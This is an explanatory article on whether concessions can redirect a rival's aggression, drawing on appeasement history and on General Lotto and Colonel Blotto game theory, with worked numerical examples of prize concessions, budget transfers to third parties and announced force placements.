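# Whether concessions to a rival can redirect its strategic aggression

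## What a concession is and what counts as redirecting a rival

In the study of conflict and competition, a concession is a voluntary and visible loss that one party accepts in order to change what a rival does. For example, a state might hand over a province, a shop might stop stocking a product that a competitor wants to sell, or a litigant might drop half of a claim. People have argued since antiquity about whether concessions calm a rival or encourage it. Since the 1950s, much of the argument has used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

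A concession can sometimes redirect a rival's aggression, so that the rival presses someone else, takes a milder course or builds different capabilities. In the standard model, where two parties contest a fixed set of prizes, a concession never helps the party that makes it. The right concession can help if the rival also faces a third party, but it leaves the third party worse off.

Strategists have long taken seriously the idea that a party can gain by accepting a loss. The economist Thomas Schelling developed a theory of it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to the Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* (2005), a popular account of his work, Schelling explained why a party can gain by limiting or worsening its own options, and he was interested in the long-run gains that short-run concessions might bring. These two strategies have different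 aims. A general who burns the bridge behind his army gives up retreat to look more dangerous, while a party that concedes usually hopes that its rival will leave it alone.

### Concessions and their near relations

The analysis needs three roles: the rival (A in formulas), the conceder (B) and a third party (C) whom the rival could also press. In a prize concession, the conceder hands the rival part of what the two are contesting. In a budget concession, it publicly discards some of its own resources. *The Art of Concession in General Lotto Games* (Chandan, Paarporn and colleagues, 2022) likens the prize concession to a firm abandoning a market and the budget concession to burning money. A conceder can also give up freedom of action, the freedom to do something the rival would dislike, as when a retailer signs away the right to open branches in a competitor's home town.

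"Voluntary" requires only that the conceder had another course open to it, even a bad one. A shopkeeper who pays a gang protection money has therefore made a concession, while one whose till the gang empties by force has suffered a defeat. "Visible" means that the rival can see the loss, even if onlookers cannot. In *Rational Appeasement* (2004), the political scientist Daniel Treisman counts secret concessions among the common practices of all the great powers.

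Unlike concessions, trades and threats carry conditions. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins calls unconditional strategic moves commitments and divides conditional ones into threats and promises. "If you sue, I will countersue" is a threat. "If you drop the suit, I will pay you" offers a trade. A conceder pays whether or not the rival drops the suit, and the rival owes nothing in return. A concession therefore needs nobody's agreement, which Chandan and colleagues see as its advantage over an alliance, since an alliance requires some way of coordinating.

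Real cases don't always fit these distinctions neatly. In 238 BC Carthage avoided a war with Rome by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) cites this as a settlement, and it was one in the sense that both sides preferred it to fighting. But only Carthage handed anything over, in return for Rome not going to war.

Appeasement, the older and more loaded word, means conceding to a challenger, or not resisting it, to avoid or delay a conflict. Some historians have used the term more favorably. Paul Kennedy, whom Treisman quotes, used it to mean settling quarrels by admitting grievances and satisfying them through negotiation and compromise, which few people would object to. In Treisman's own definition, the appeaser gives something up without negotiation and hopes this will avoid or delay conflict. Munich in 1938 made this kind of policy notorious.

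### What a concession might change

A concession can affect whether a rival fights or settles. Suppose two neighbours dispute a strip of land along a fence. One lets the other have the strip, and the other drops the lawsuit he was preparing.

A concession can change which capabilities a rival builds. Suppose a café stops serving dinner, and the café across the street, which had been saving for a second espresso machine, buys a pizza oven instead. The rival is as ambitious as before and may end up richer, but its new oven does little harm to the first café's coffee business.

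A concession can instead change whom the rival targets. For example, a boy gives the school bully his dessert, and the bully spends the rest of lunch picking on the children at the next table. Those children are worse off because of a concession they had no say in.

### How the rival may respond

A concession may satisfy the rival by giving it what it wanted, or enough of it that the rest is not worth a fight. Treisman describes one way this could happen, an idea he takes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Aggression may be an inferior good, meaning something people buy less of as they grow richer, such as instant noodles. A concession makes the rival richer, so it would then choose less aggression.

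It may turn elsewhere. Here its ambition is intact, but the conceder is no longer its best prospect.

The rival may take the concession, wait, and return when it is ready. Winston Churchill described an appeaser as someone who feeds a crocodile, "hoping it will eat him last". If the crocodile does eat him last, it eats other people first, so feeding it redirects it for a while. Delay can also be useful in itself. Treisman considers a challenger whose long-run aims are unlimited but who asks for only a limited amount each time. He grants that yielding to it only postpones the fight, but argues that yielding may help a state survive longer if the resources it saves deter other challengers.

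Finally, the rival may respond to a concession by pressing harder. Baliga and Sjöström call one version of this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. If wealth brings power, the payment makes the recipient a bigger threat. A rival can also press harder without gaining strength, because it concludes that a party that yielded once will yield again.

A satisfied rival and a waiting rival both stop pressing for some time after a concession, so anyone who judges the concession by that calm will confuse the two.

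### The test for redirection

A concession redirects a rival if the rival's target, course of action or capability-building differs from what it would have been without the concession. A rival that attacks someone else a month after receiving a concession may have planned to do so all along, in which case the conceder gave something up without changing the rival's behavior. Even if the rival keeps pressing, it may still have changed course, because without the concession it might have pressed harder.

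The comparison is easy in a mathematical model because one can solve the game with and without the concession. Chandan and colleagues do this, and they call a concession beneficial only if the conceder ends up with strictly more than it would have had without it. This is a stricter requirement than redirection. Suppose a conceder holds prizes worth 10 and expects to keep 5 of that value. It gives up prizes worth 2, the rival eases off, and the conceder keeps 4.5 of the remaining 8. Its share of what it still defends has risen from 50% to about 56%, so the concession did redirect the rival. But the conceder has 0.5 less than it would have had without conceding, and it would have needed to keep more than 5 of the 8 to benefit.

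Except in a model, nobody can observe what the rival would have done without the concession. Historians have to infer it from the rival's earlier plans or from similar rivals that received nothing, while experimenters can assign concessions at random. The result also depends on the period compared, since a rival that waits three years before attacking counts as redirected over two years but not over ten. A concession can also change a rival's behaviour by making it more aggressive, so whether the conceder gained is a separate question.

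### The game theory a reader needs

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every player is making a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing course alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Paarporn and Marden (2026) explain in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that players competing for several prizes generally have to randomise, because an opponent can exploit any allocation it can foresee. For example, if a defender always guards the same gate, the attacker can use a different one.

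In a constant-sum game the players' winnings always add up to the same total, so with two players, whatever one gains the other loses. War is not constant-sum, because fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Baliga and Sjöström start by observing that both sides would usually do better if the expected loser paid off the expected winner and nobody fought. Such a payment can't benefit both sides in a two-player constant-sum game, where there is no destruction to avoid. With three players, A and B can both gain, provided that C loses.

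The main formal results are based on the General Lotto game. Each side spreads a budget over several prizes, and the higher spender on each prize wins it. Players must stay within their budgets only on average, so a player with 10 units may flip a coin and spend 20 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Paarporn and Marden describe this as a relaxation of the Colonel Blotto game, which dates from 1921 and never allows a player to exceed its budget. This relaxation makes the mathematics far easier.

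A front is the set of prizes the rival contests with one opponent, so a rival that faces both B and C has two fronts. Each front's value-to-budget ratio is the value at stake divided by the defender's budget, and it measures how attractive the front is to the rival. For example, a front worth 12 whose defender has a budget of 4 has a ratio of 3, which makes it more attractive than a front worth 10 whose defender has a budget of 5, where the ratio is 2.

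A commitment is a step that others can see and that the party taking it cannot easily undo. Collins illustrates it with chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver tears out the steering wheel and throws it from the window, the other does best to swerve. A concession can also be a commitment. In the model of Chandan and colleagues, the conceder's choice is binding and everyone knows of it before the rival divides its budget. If the conceder could quietly take the prize back, the rival would have little reason to change its plans. *When showing your hand pays off* (2020) covers a halfway case, in which a player keeps its claim to a prize by publicly stationing a force there, and the rival either sends an equal force or leaves that prize alone.

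A player's type is a fact about it that others cannot observe, such as its resolve or how far its aims extend. Baliga and Sjöström separate hidden facts about preferences, such as how much a rival would mind a war, from hidden facts about capabilities, such as how good its weapons are. They also describe a "dominant strategy hawk", a player who attacks no matter what the other side does, so no concession will stop it. The conceder may not know whether it is facing such a player. The rival, in turn, cannot see how much more the conceder would give up.

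Strategic substitutes and complements describe how one side's best response shifts when the other becomes more or less aggressive. With substitutes, a rival responds to restraint by pushing harder. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who looks ready to swerve gives the other a reason to keep going straight. With complements, a rival answers restraint with restraint. This can happen between two armed neighbours who both prefer peace but fear being second to strike. Each one's fear increases the other's, so a visible step back by one gives the other a reason to step back too.

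Baliga and Sjöström find both patterns in simple games where each side chooses between a hawkish and a dovish move. The moves are substitutes when the hawkish side is trying to seize a bargaining position, and complements when the hawkish move is an attack that favours whoever strikes first. So pulling troops out of a disputed valley could calm a rival that feared an attack but embolden one that wanted the valley. The distinction also matters when rivals compete on more than one front. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer show that a firm's move in one market can change its competitors' strategies in a second, and that whether aggression in the first market gives the firm a strategic advantage depends partly on whether the firms face substitutes or complements.

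### The questions in order

Machiavelli saw that the number of parties matters. Treisman quotes his warning that those who yield to a threat only invite further extortion, and then the caveat that follows it: the warning applies to a state with one enemy, and a state with several does better to hand some possessions to one of them and win it over. Machiavelli was counting the conceder's enemies. For redirection, the count that comes first is of the rival's possible targets, because a conceder cannot size a gift until it knows how attractive the alternative is, and cannot tell whether the gift is dangerous until it knows what the gift will be. A reader judging a proposed concession should therefore ask:

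1. Is there another target, or another course, that the rival would find worth its while?
2. What should the conceder give up, and how much of it?
3. Does the gift make the rival stronger, and can the rival turn that strength against the conceder?
4. What will the rival and the onlookers infer about the conceder from the fact that it gave way?
5. Do experiments and past cases agree with the answers that the theory gives?

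## Calculating whether the rival would turn to another target

A rival will turn to another target only if that target is more attractive. In the General Lotto game, this depends on five numbers. Three are the budgets of the rival, the conceder and the third party, written X_A, X_B and X_C. The other two are the total values of the prizes on the rival's two fronts, Φ_B against the conceder and Φ_C against the third party.

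### What each side wins when two parties compete

The simplest version of this game has two players and a single prize. In *Allocation Games with Caps*, the game theorist Sergiu Hart lists research races and political campaigns among the settings where such games arise.

Suppose the weaker player has a budget of 4 and the stronger player a budget of 8. In equilibrium, the stronger player spends a random amount between 0 and 16, with every amount equally likely, which averages 8. Against that plan, spending 4 wins a quarter of the time and spending 8 wins half the time, so each unit adds 1/16 to the chance of winning. The weaker player spends 4 units on average and therefore wins 25% of the time. It must also be unpredictable, so half the time it spends nothing, and the other half it spends a random amount between 0 and 16, just as its opponent does.

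In general, a player with budget X who faces an opponent with budget Y over prizes worth Φ can expect to win:

- Φ × X/(2Y) if it is the weaker side (X ≤ Y)
- Φ × (1 − Y/(2X)) if it is the stronger side (X > Y)

Paarporn and Marden point out that this result depends only on the total value of the prizes and the ratio of the two budgets, not on the number of prizes or their individual values. The same formula therefore covers a dispute over one large province and a dispute over twenty small ones.

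The General Lotto game is this simple because its budgets only have to hold on average, but that overstates a very weak player's payoff. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) compares it with the Colonel Blotto game, where players can never overspend. With ten equal prizes, the two games give the weaker side the same payoff as long as it has at least a fifth of its opponent's budget. If it has less than a tenth, the opponent can outbid it on every prize and it wins nothing, whereas the Lotto formula still gives it up to 5% of the total value. The Lotto figures are therefore unreliable for a conceder that is hopelessly outmatched.

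### Why no concession helps with only two parties

If the same two players contest prizes worth 10, the conceder expects to win 25% of that value, or 2.5, because it has the budget of 4.

If the weaker side hands over a prize worth 2, it wins 25% of the remaining 8, or 2. If it keeps all its prizes and discards one unit of its budget, its share falls to 3/16 and it wins about 1.9. Both concessions leave it worse off, and would with any other numbers. The conceder's payoff is the value at stake multiplied by its share. A budget concession reduces only the share, and a prize concession reduces only the value, because the share depends only on the budgets. This is Chandan and colleagues' entire proof, and it applies to the stronger side as well.

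The share doesn't change after a prize concession because the rival has nowhere else to spend its budget. Kovenock and Roberson describe the budgets in such games as "use-it-or-lose-it," meaning that unspent units are worth nothing to the player. So when the conceder gives up a fifth of the prizes, the rival brings the same 8 units to the remaining four fifths, and the pressure on them does not ease.

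### How the rival divides its budget between two fronts

A third party gives the rival's budget somewhere to go. Chandan and colleagues first circulated their analysis of this case as a working paper in 2021, then presented it at a conference in 2022, and the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published it in 2026. The game runs in three stages:

1. B publicly gives up a prize or part of its budget, and cannot take it back.
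2. A sees what B has done and divides its own budget between the two fronts.
3. A plays one General Lotto game against B and another against C, using the budget it has assigned to each.

B and C each care only about their own front. A wants the largest total from both fronts, and it keeps any prize that B conceded.

Finding B's best move requires working backwards from A's decision in stage 2. In the earlier example of the value-to-budget ratio, B's front is worth 12 and B has a budget of 4, for a ratio of 3. C's front is worth 10 and C has a budget of 5, for a ratio of 2. Here, A has a budget of 6.

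As long as A spends less than 4 against B, it is the weaker side there, and the payoff formula gives it 12/(2 × 4) = 1.5 for each unit it spends. Against C, each unit earns 10/(2 × 5) = 1. Each return is half the front's value-to-budget ratio, so A starts with B's front, where the ratio is higher.

Beyond 4 units A becomes the stronger side against B, and its returns start to diminish, since it already wins most of the time. If it spends an amount s against B, its payoff there is 12 × (1 − 4/(2s)), and one more unit adds roughly 24/s². That return drops to 1, the return available on C's front, when s reaches √24, or about 4.9. A spends 4.9 against B and sends the remaining 1.1 to C. With symbols in place of the numbers, A turns to C once its spending against B reaches

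s = √(Φ_B·X_B·X_C/Φ_C)

Whether A then turns to C depends on its budget. If its whole budget is smaller than s, A spends everything on its other opponent and nothing on C. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024), which studies transfers of resources between the rival's two opponents, covers the same case. If A's budget exceeds s by no more than C's own budget, the excess goes to C, as above. If it exceeds s by more than that, A can be the stronger side on both fronts, and it divides its budget between them in proportion to √(Φ·X) on each. Chandan and colleagues take these rules from a 2012 paper in which Kovenock and Roberson first solved the three-party game.

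When the two ratios are equal and A's budget is no larger than B's and C's combined, a range of divisions earns A the same amount, and the theory doesn't determine which one A will choose.

### The price of sending the rival elsewhere

If B's front has the higher ratio, B can make C's front the rival's first choice by giving prizes away until its own ratio falls below C's. The ratios are equal when (Φ_B − v)/X_B = Φ_C/X_C, where v is the value conceded. Solving for v gives the threshold:

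v* = Φ_B − Φ_C·X_B/X_C

B has to concede slightly more than v*, because at exactly v* the rival, A, is indifferent. In the example, v* is 12 − 10 × 4/5 = 4. If B concedes a little over 4, about a third of its front, A spends about 5 units against C and has about 1 left for B. B then wins about 7 of its remaining 8, compared with 4.9 before the concession.

Conceding the threshold amount, v*, is not always worthwhile for B. Chandan and colleagues give six conditions, each sufficient to make it worthwhile, and each compares what B gets before the concession with what it gets afterwards. There is one condition for each combination of three starting positions and two outcomes. Before the concession, the rival may be sending its whole budget against a B that can match it, sending its whole budget against a B that cannot, or already sending some of its budget against C. After the concession, the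 rival leaves B alone completely if C's budget is at least as large as the rival's. If C's budget is smaller, the rival still sends part of its budget against B.

The conditions require that B's front starts with the higher ratio and that B and C's combined budget is at least as large as the rival's. The value B concedes, plus what it still expects to lose afterwards, must also be less than it would have lost by conceding nothing.

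The comparison is simplest when B and C are each at least as strong as the rival. Measuring all budgets in units of the rival's, so that X_A = 1, the condition is

v* < Φ_B/(2X_B)

The right-hand side is what B expects to lose if it makes no concession. So B should make a concession to turn the rival away from B's front if what it gives up is worth less than that expected loss.

Rearranging shows that C, the alternative target, must have a ratio more than 1 − 1/(2X_B) times B's. That fraction is one half if B's budget equals the rival's, three quarters if it is twice the rival's, and nine tenths if it is five times the rival's. A strong conceder loses little to the rival anyway, so only a small concession is worth making, and a small concession works only if the third party is already almost as attractive a target.

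This is why Chandan and colleagues find that concessions benefit the conceder when the two ratios are close. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because they cover only a concession of v*. A conceder that doesn't meet them would still have to calculate its payoff from conceding other amounts before ruling out a concession.

In their summary of the journal version, Paarporn and Marden report the same main results as in the conference paper. They use the name "value concession" and let the conceder hand over any amount of value, so it need not find a single prize of the right size. They also note that the favourable cases have positive measure, meaning they fill a whole region of possible budgets and values. A conceder could therefore be slightly wrong about the budgets and values and still be in that region.

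### A worked case

Let all three budgets be 1, with B's front worth 1.2 and C's front worth 1.

The ratios are then 1.2 and 1, so A begins with B. A would turn to C only after spending √1.2, or about 1.1. Its budget is 1, so it spends everything against B. Equal budgets split a front evenly, so A and B get 0.60 each. Nobody attacks C, which keeps its full 1.00.

The threshold is 1.2 − 1 = 0.20, well below the 0.60 that B expects to lose, so the concession should benefit B. Suppose B hands over 0.21. Its remaining front is then worth 0.99, which puts its ratio just below C's, so A moves its entire budget to C's front. B keeps the full 0.99. A and C split C's front and get 0.50 each. With the 0.21 from B, A gets 0.71 in all.

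The size of the gift matters a great deal, as the payoffs for other amounts show:

| B concedes | B ends with | C ends with | A ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.19 | 0.505 | 1.00 | 0.695 |
| 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

If the concession is below the threshold, A accepts it but does not turn to another target, so conceding 0.10 leaves B worse off than conceding nothing. B's payoff nearly doubles as the concession rises from 0.19 to 0.21. Conceding more than that only lowers B's payoff, which at 0.60 is the same as if B had conceded nothing.

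A's own payoff hardly changes near the threshold. At exactly 0.20, A would end up with 0.70 whichever front it attacked, so it loses nothing by switching. This makes A easy to redirect, but a slight change in how it sees the two fronts could also make it switch back.

B gains 0.39 from conceding 0.21, A gains 0.11 and C loses 0.50. C's loss exceeds B's gain whenever a prize concession helps B. A always gains, because after the concession it could keep its budget divided exactly as before. It would then own the conceded prize outright, instead of having only a chance of winning it, and would do as well as before on everything else. The three payoffs add up to the same total before and after the concession (2.2 here), so C loses whatever A and B gain between them.

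*When showing your hand pays off* treats the third player as a member of the conceder's team, whose presence can distract the adversary. In this example, C loses half of its front by being the distraction. B's calculation leaves out C's losses even if B regards C as a friend, so a conceder that cares about the third player would have to add those losses separately.

### Where the same concession fails

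Suppose B's front is worth 2.5 instead of 1.2, with everything else unchanged. If B concedes nothing, it gets half of that, or 1.25. The threshold is now 1.5, and conceding just over that would leave B with a little under 1. A smaller concession wouldn't help, since A would keep its whole budget on B's front and B would get half of a smaller amount. With equal budgets, a concession can benefit B only if its front is worth less than twice as much as C's. Otherwise, B would have to give up at least as much as it would gain by redirecting A.

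If a rival is strong enough to contest both fronts, a concession can barely redirect it and leave both of its opponents worse off. Suppose the fronts are again worth 1.2 and 1, but B and C have budgets of only 0.4 each. A's budget of 1 exceeds their combined 0.8, so it outspends both of them at once, putting about 52% of its budget against B. If B concedes 0.21, the share of its budget that A spends against B falls only to just under 50%. B's payoff falls from about 0.46 to 0.40, and C's from about 0.42 to 0.40.

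By the test in the previous section, the concession redirected the rival, because about two percentage points of its budget moved from B to C. But B gave up 0.21 to get that small shift. When A's budget is smaller than those of B and C combined, it must choose which of them to target first, and a small change in the ratios can reverse that choice. A rival that can overpower both defenders doesn't face this choice, so it adjusts only slightly.

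The payoff formula shows that no other amount would work better while A outspends both defenders. In that situation B's payoff is

½ × (P + √(P·Q)), where P = Φ_B·X_B and Q = Φ_C·X_C

Anything that lowers Φ_B also lowers P and B's payoff. With these numbers, a gift so large that A no longer outspends B would leave B with less than a quarter of a unit.

Even if B and C have enough combined budget to make the rival, A, choose between them, a concession may not benefit B. With the same two fronts and equal budgets for B and C, a concession just over the threshold starts to benefit B only when B and C each have about 53% of A's budget. At exactly 50% each, A still has enough left after dealing with C to put serious pressure on B.

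B can also misjudge what A wants. With budgets of 1 again, if A values C's front at only 0.9 but B believes the figure is 1, B hands over 0.21 and expects A to leave. But B's remaining front is worth 0.99 to A, more than the 0.9 for C's, so A stays. B ends up with 0.495, when it would have had 0.60 if it had done nothing.

The true threshold in that case was 0.30. If B had conceded 0.31, it would have kept 0.89 whether the threshold was 0.30 or B's original estimate. This safer concession would have left B 0.10 worse off than the ideal gift, whereas giving slightly too little left it about 0.40 worse off. A conceder that has decided to concede but is unsure of the rival's values should therefore give somewhat more than its best estimate of the threshold.

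### Why discarding resources fails even with a third party

B can make its front less attractive to the rival by handing over a prize, which lowers the front's value relative to the budget defending it. Discarding budget has the opposite effect. The front is as valuable as before but has fewer resources to defend it, so its value-to-budget ratio rises and it becomes a more attractive target.

Chandan and colleagues prove that a budget concession never helps B in the three-party game, whatever the budgets and values. In the worked case, if B throws away 0.2 of its budget, its ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.5, but A still spends about 98% of its budget against B, and B's payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.49.

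At best, B loses nothing by discarding part of its budget. Suppose B's front is worth only 0.9 and all budgets are 1, so that A is already spending everything against C and B keeps the full 0.9. B could discard 0.05 of its budget and still keep 0.9, because its ratio of front value to budget would stay below C's. If it discarded 0.2, its ratio would rise to 1.125 and A would spend about 85% of its budget on B's front. That would leave B with 0.42 instead of 0.9, even though it had not been using the discarded resources to fight anyone.

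Discarding budget can sometimes shift the rival's spending to another target and still leave the conceder worse off, so someone who looked only at the rival's spending could wrongly conclude that the concession had worked. Suppose B and C have budgets of 0.4 each and the rival, A, outspends both. If B discards 0.1, A needs less to overpower it, so A cuts its spending against B from about 52% of its budget to about 49% and uses the difference against C. But B's budget has fallen by a quarter, far more than A's spending against it, and B's payoff drops from 0.46 to 0.37.

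### What the calculation assumes

These results assume that A has no reason to save any of its budget. If A could keep what it didn't spend, it would weigh spending on each front against saving the money, and a concession might lead it to spend less overall instead of moving to C. Modeling a rival that chooses how much to spend, as a company does when it sets its research budget, requires a different kind of contest. Chandan and colleagues also hold A's budget constant after the gift. In the worked case, A receives something worth 0.21, but none of it adds to the resources A can use against B.

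The concession must also be visible and final, as the previous section explained. If B could reclaim the 0.21 after A had committed its budget to C, A would expect this, still value B's front at 1.2, and stay there.

All the parties must also know the values, and A's valuation determines which front it turns to. If A has a grudge against B, it may value B's losses in themselves, and the market price of B's front would then understate how attractive it is to A. Kovenock and Roberson show that when A and its opponent disagree about which prizes on a front matter most, the game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, even if budgets and values stay the same. No single formula gives A's return in that case, so B can't compute an exact threshold.

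In the model, the winner of each prize also takes all of it. Economists often use a different rule, named after Gordon Tullock, in which each side's share of the prize equals its share of the spending. Chandan and colleagues suspect that prize concessions would help under that rule too, but leave the question for future work. B's payoff jumps at the threshold because A earns a constant return until its spending matches the defender's budget. Under Tullock's rule, returns diminish from the start, so the shift should be more gradual and the benefit probably smaller.

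The assumption that C does nothing seems the hardest to defend. In the worked case, B's concession loses C half of its front. C could concede 0.02 as well, reducing its front to 0.98, just below B's 0.99, and A would turn back to B. C would then keep 0.98, while B would be left with 0.495, less than if it had never conceded. B would be tempted to concede a little more, and C to respond again, with A gaining a prize at every step. Chandan and colleagues list the case where both opponents can concede as an open question. Until it is solved, B should check whether C can foresee the redirection and has the means to respond.

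## Choosing what to give up

Handing over a prize suits a party whose front is only slightly more attractive to the rival than the alternative. Other parties may do better by giving up resources, surprise, room to grow or an entire market. Some of these concessions work even when the rival has no other opponent. The rule that no concession helps between two parties assumes that both sides place the same value on each prize, that the rival uses no resources to hold a conceded prize, and that fighting destroys none of the value at stake. A concession may help if any of these assumptions is false.

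### Giving resources to the rival's other opponent

B never gains by discarding part of its budget, but it can gain by giving part to C. *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008) shows when such a gift leaves both B and C better off. It is an early version of their 2012 paper on the three-party game.

*Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) gives an example in which the rival, A, has a budget of 1. B's front is worth 10 and B has a budget of 1.2, a value-to-budget ratio of about 8. C's front is worth 12 and C has a budget of 0.4, a ratio of 30. A therefore starts with C, spends about 0.76 there until its returns fall to what B's front offers, and sends the remaining 0.24 against B.

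Suppose B transfers 0.3 from its budget to C. A now spends about 0.87 of its budget on C's front before B's front becomes equally rewarding, so only 0.13 goes to B's front. B has lost a quarter of its budget, but A's spending against it has fallen by almost half.

| B gives C | B ends with | C ends with | A ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 3.16 | 9.84 |
| 0.10 | 9.15 | 3.69 | 9.16 |
| 0.30 | 9.27 | 4.83 | 7.89 |
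| 0.45 | 9.16 | 5.83 | 7.00 |
| 0.50 | 4.83 | 10.16 | 7.01 |

Here C gains and A loses, unlike with a prize concession. A sends more against C than before, but C is much better armed.

The last row shows what happens when B gives away too much. Once B has given away about 0.47, its own front has the higher ratio, so A starts with B instead of C, and B's payoff drops by almost half. The harmful mistake with resources is therefore to give slightly too much, whereas with prizes it is to give slightly too little.

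Write r_B and r_C for the two value-to-budget ratios. When A outspends C but not B, as it does here, some gift from B to C benefits both if and only if

(X_B + X_C)/X_A > 2√(r_B/r_C)

In the example the left-hand side is 1.6 and the right-hand side about 1.05. The further C's ratio lies above B's, the easier it is to meet the condition. If A can outspend both of its opponents, the condition becomes

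1 − X_C/X_B > 2√(r_B/r_C)

The left-hand side is always below 1, so C's ratio must be more than four times B's. If A already spends everything against C, B keeps its whole front and gains nothing from a gift.

Chandan and colleagues conclude that gifts of budget, unlike prize concessions, suit large differences between the two ratios. In the example, only C could use a prize concession, because A prefers C's front. C would have to concede about 8.67 of its 12 to turn A away, and would keep 3.33, barely more than the 3.16 it gets by conceding nothing. B's gift of 0.3 raises C to 4.83 and requires C to give up nothing. In the earlier case with ratios of 1.2 and 1, a prize concession worked well, but no gift of budget could have helped both parties, because only C could usefully give and C already kept its entire front.

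The rule has exceptions. When B and C together have about twice the rival's budget, a gift can benefit both even if their ratios are almost equal. The gain is tiny, though, because any sizeable gift would make the giver's front more attractive to the rival than the recipient's.

The choice between prizes and resources depends partly on the order in which the rival presses its opponents. A party that the rival presses first can give up prizes, while one that it presses with whatever it has left can give resources. Kovenock and Roberson find that the richer party always transfers resources to the poorer one.

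A must see the gift before it divides its budget, or B has weakened itself for nothing. Kovenock and Roberson argue that a gift to another party is unusually credible because both parties would have to cooperate to reverse it. But C has to accept the gift, and some resources, such as a hospital's reputation, can't be transferred.

Kovenock and Roberson suggest that their model could explain Lend-Lease, the programme under which the United States sent the Soviet Union supplies worth an estimated $9 billion to $11 billion in the four years after Germany invaded in 1941. As the model requires, Germany fought on separate fronts and could move forces between them. But in the model, B doesn't care what happens on C's front. The United States wanted Germany beaten on both fronts, so it had a reason to send supplies even if Germany moved no forces in response.

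#### When the parties are unsure of the budgets

Hakobyan and colleagues consider the case where B and C know A's budget only to within some percentage. They look for a gift that benefits both parties whatever A's budget is within that range. In their example, such a gift exists when the uncertainty is 20% but not when it is 40%. Their formula gives a limit of about 24%.

B has less room to overestimate A's strength than to underestimate it. If A's budget is 0.6 instead of the expected 1, A spends all of it against C even without a gift, so B keeps its full 10 and a gift can't improve on that. The gift still helps B if A is up to about 50% stronger than expected.

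Uncertainty about each other's budgets matters less in this example, where some gift is still safe when that uncertainty is 40%. Hakobyan and colleagues also prove that for any uncertainty below 100%, there are games in which some gift is safe. They count a gift as safe only if it brings a gain in every possible case, so a party willing to accept a good bet could give in more situations.

#### Exchanging prizes and resources together

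B and C can also give each other prizes. For example, one opposition party might stop campaigning in a few districts so that another can contest them against the government. In *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*, Shah and Marden (2024) let B and C transfer budget and prizes at the same time. They prove that some combination benefits both in almost every game, whereas transferring budget alone fails to do so in large regions of the parameter space.

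A gift of budget alone can easily fail. In one pair of games, the rival and B each have a budget of 1, and C has 0.6. If B's front is worth 1 and C's is worth 1.2, B can give C some budget and both gain. If the two values are swapped, every possible gift hurts at least one of B and C.

In the second game, a small exchange makes both players better off. B's front is now worth 1.2 and C's is worth 1. Without any exchange, B expects about 1.024 and C about 0.424. Suppose B gives C 0.05 of its budget, and C lets B contest prizes worth 0.05 in return. B then expects about 1.043 and C about 0.451. The gift alone would have left B slightly worse off, but the extra prizes more than make up for that loss.

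Shah and Marden claim that an exchange exists in almost every game, but not that the gains are large. The parties still have to find the right exchange, agree on it and make it binding. Two parties that can do this have an alliance, so the result has little bearing on a conceder that must act alone.

### Announcing where one will fight

A party that announces where it will place its resources gives up surprise. According to Chandan and colleagues, the rival must still match the announced force to take the prize, so the announcement does not give the prize away.

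Suppose A has a budget of 1, B has 0.9 and C has 0.8. B's front is worth 1.5, including one prize worth 0.5, and C's front is worth 1. Without an announcement, A spends everything against B, and B's expected payoff is 0.675. Suppose instead that B publicly commits 0.09 to the prize worth 0.5. A does best to match that force and take the prize, which leaves A with 0.91. The rest of B's front is then slightly less attractive to A than C's, so A sends about 0.8 to C and 0.1 to B. B's expected payoff rises to about 0.935.

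If B had handed over the same prize, it would have ended up with about 0.916. The announcement is slightly better for B because A has to spend some of its budget to collect the prize. Most of B's gain comes from C, as it does after a prize concession. C had kept its whole front and now keeps about half.

Announcing is less promising when there is no third party. *When showing your hand pays off* proves that the weaker of two parties never gains by announcing a force on a single prize. *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) extends this to announcements on several prizes at once, and finds that a stronger party can gain.

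The stronger party can gain by stationing more on one prize than the rival's entire budget, if that prize is valuable enough. Suppose B has a budget of 1.5, A has a budget of 1, and the prizes are worth 10 in total. B normally expects to win 6.67. If one prize is worth 8, B can station slightly over 1 on it. A can't match that and withdraws from that prize. B then expects another 0.5 from the remaining prizes, for a total of about 8.5. If the largest prize is worth only 5, the same move gives B about 6.25, which is less than the 6.67 it would otherwise expect.

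This exception to the rule that conceding never helps between two parties depends on how the model handles the announcement. In an ordinary General Lotto game, A could gamble on occasionally outspending B on the big prize. After B's announcement, A must either match B's whole force there from its actual budget or give up the prize. A real rival that could still launch a surprise attack on the announced position would reduce B's gain.

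A weaker party can also gain if the two sides want different things. Paarporn and colleagues study a contest over two prizes, where each side values a different one more. If B publicly stations a force on its favourite, A may give up that prize because it cares more about the other. Such games can have several equilibria, some bad for B. In the case they plot, announcing improves on B's second-best equilibrium by up to 20% but on its best usually by no more than 1%, so it mainly protects B against a bad equilibrium.

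### Leaving a target undefended

A defender can let an attacker see a weak position instead of announcing a strong one. Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson modelled this in *Choosing What to Protect* (2007). In their model, a defender protects several sites without knowing the attacker's preferences, and the attacker sees the defences before choosing a site.

In this model, protecting one site makes an attack on the others more likely. The defender may therefore leave a site open, even if protecting it would cost nothing.

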